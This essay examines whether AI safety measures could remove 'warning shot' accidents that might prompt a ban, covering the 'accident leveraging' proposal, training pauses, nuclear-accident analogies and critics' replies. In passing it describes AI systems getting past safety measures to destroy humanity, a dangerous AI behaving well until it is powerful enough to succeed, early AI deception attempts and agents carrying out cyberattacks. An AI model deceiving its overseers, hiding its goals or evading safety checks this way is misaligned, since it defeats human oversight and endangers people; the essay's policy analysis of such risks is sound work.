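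Pauses and limits on computing power are more like persuading the climber to stop at four feet. While a pause holds, AI gains little power, so the second and third premises give little reason to object. A pause that ends suddenly is an exception, because developers could then use the progress they had accumulated. One commenter in an online discussion of the paper considered pausing the central safety proposal and thought the philosophers had overlooked it.

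Slowing AI development can make the eventual failure less harmful, which is the opposite of the argument's conclusion. Suppose a failure is certain to come in three years, and the potential damage starts at 10 units and doubles every year. The failure would do 80 units of damage. If the damage instead doubled every two years, the failure would do about 28. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their argument might support.

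Many companies combine pauses in development with safety work that lets them build stronger models. Anthropic is using its six-week training delay partly to improve alignment, which may later allow it to train and release a stronger model with more confidence. Whether such a delay makes an eventual failure worse depends on what the company does after the delay ends.

### Whether small failures teach enough

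*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) uses a hypothetical case to show how preventing a smaller disaster can remove an early warning. A safety measure stops an AI system that could destroy a small city, so nobody sees a reason to halt AI development. Some years later, a stronger system gets past the same safety measure and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned further development in time.

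The later paper doesn't assume that failure is certain. It describes four ways humanity could survive: AI progress hits a scientific limit, people ban dangerous research, AI systems' goals don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals do. If each has a 50% chance of working when the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think accidents could make a ban more likely, and recommend "accident leveraging", which means using accidents and near misses to push for a ban.

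Nuclear power offers some support. The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania injured nobody but had a large effect on the industry. The three philosophers say that nobody has built a US nuclear plant from scratch since, though two new reactors opened at an existing plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. They also cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships.

But Three Mile Island didn't prevent the much worse accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union seven years later. Before the 2011 meltdown at Fukushima in Japan, several analyses had predicted that a large tsunami could overwhelm the plant's defences, according to the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*. A country can respond strongly to its own accident while others carry on as before. In terms of the calculation above, r was well above zero.

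Three Mile Island also suggests that people can learn from a failure without letting it do its full damage. The reactor's containment building held in most of the radioactive material, but the accident still alarmed the public. Safety measures can therefore limit harm without hiding the warning, if people hear about the near miss.

Large disasters don't guarantee a good response either. Covid-19 caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, but governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 analysis. It argues that an AI disaster would lead to effective restrictions only if people noticed it, blamed AI and turned against further development. After a pandemic, for example, it could be impossible to tell whether AI had helped someone design the virus. And instead of turning against further development, people might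 invest in more AI for defence.

The Option Space, an online newsletter, looked at cases including Chernobyl, the ozone layer and Covid-19. It found that international agreements seemed more likely when the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, and a suitable institution and a workable solution already existed. Preparing the institution and the solution in advance may do more to make a warning useful than allowing a larger accident.

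Minor incidents can also reassure people. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* points out that an early attempt by an AI to deceive someone may look amateurish, like a small child making threats.

The events of 2026 suggest that AI companies can learn from failures far less severe than one that kills 10,000 people. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training that year, and Amodei cited cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents as one reason he wanted to slow down. Theo Bearman, a former UK government adviser on AI regulation, called an OpenAI incident in July "a quintessential warning shot", Common Dreams reported. A safety measure that prevents only the largest disasters would still allow many such warnings. But pauses of a few weeks are much less than the ban that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have in mind.

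Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents* (2025), doubt that it's permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also think there may be no useful warning, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed. In that case, giving up safety measures would lead to deaths without anyone learning from them. They add that people who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility when they campaigned afterwards.

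Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want more effort to go into turning accidents into effective policy. However, they wrote in their original paper that people who take this approach seriously may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident over licensing AI models beforehand, partly because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. Someone could accept their advice on preparing for accidents and still favour licensing.
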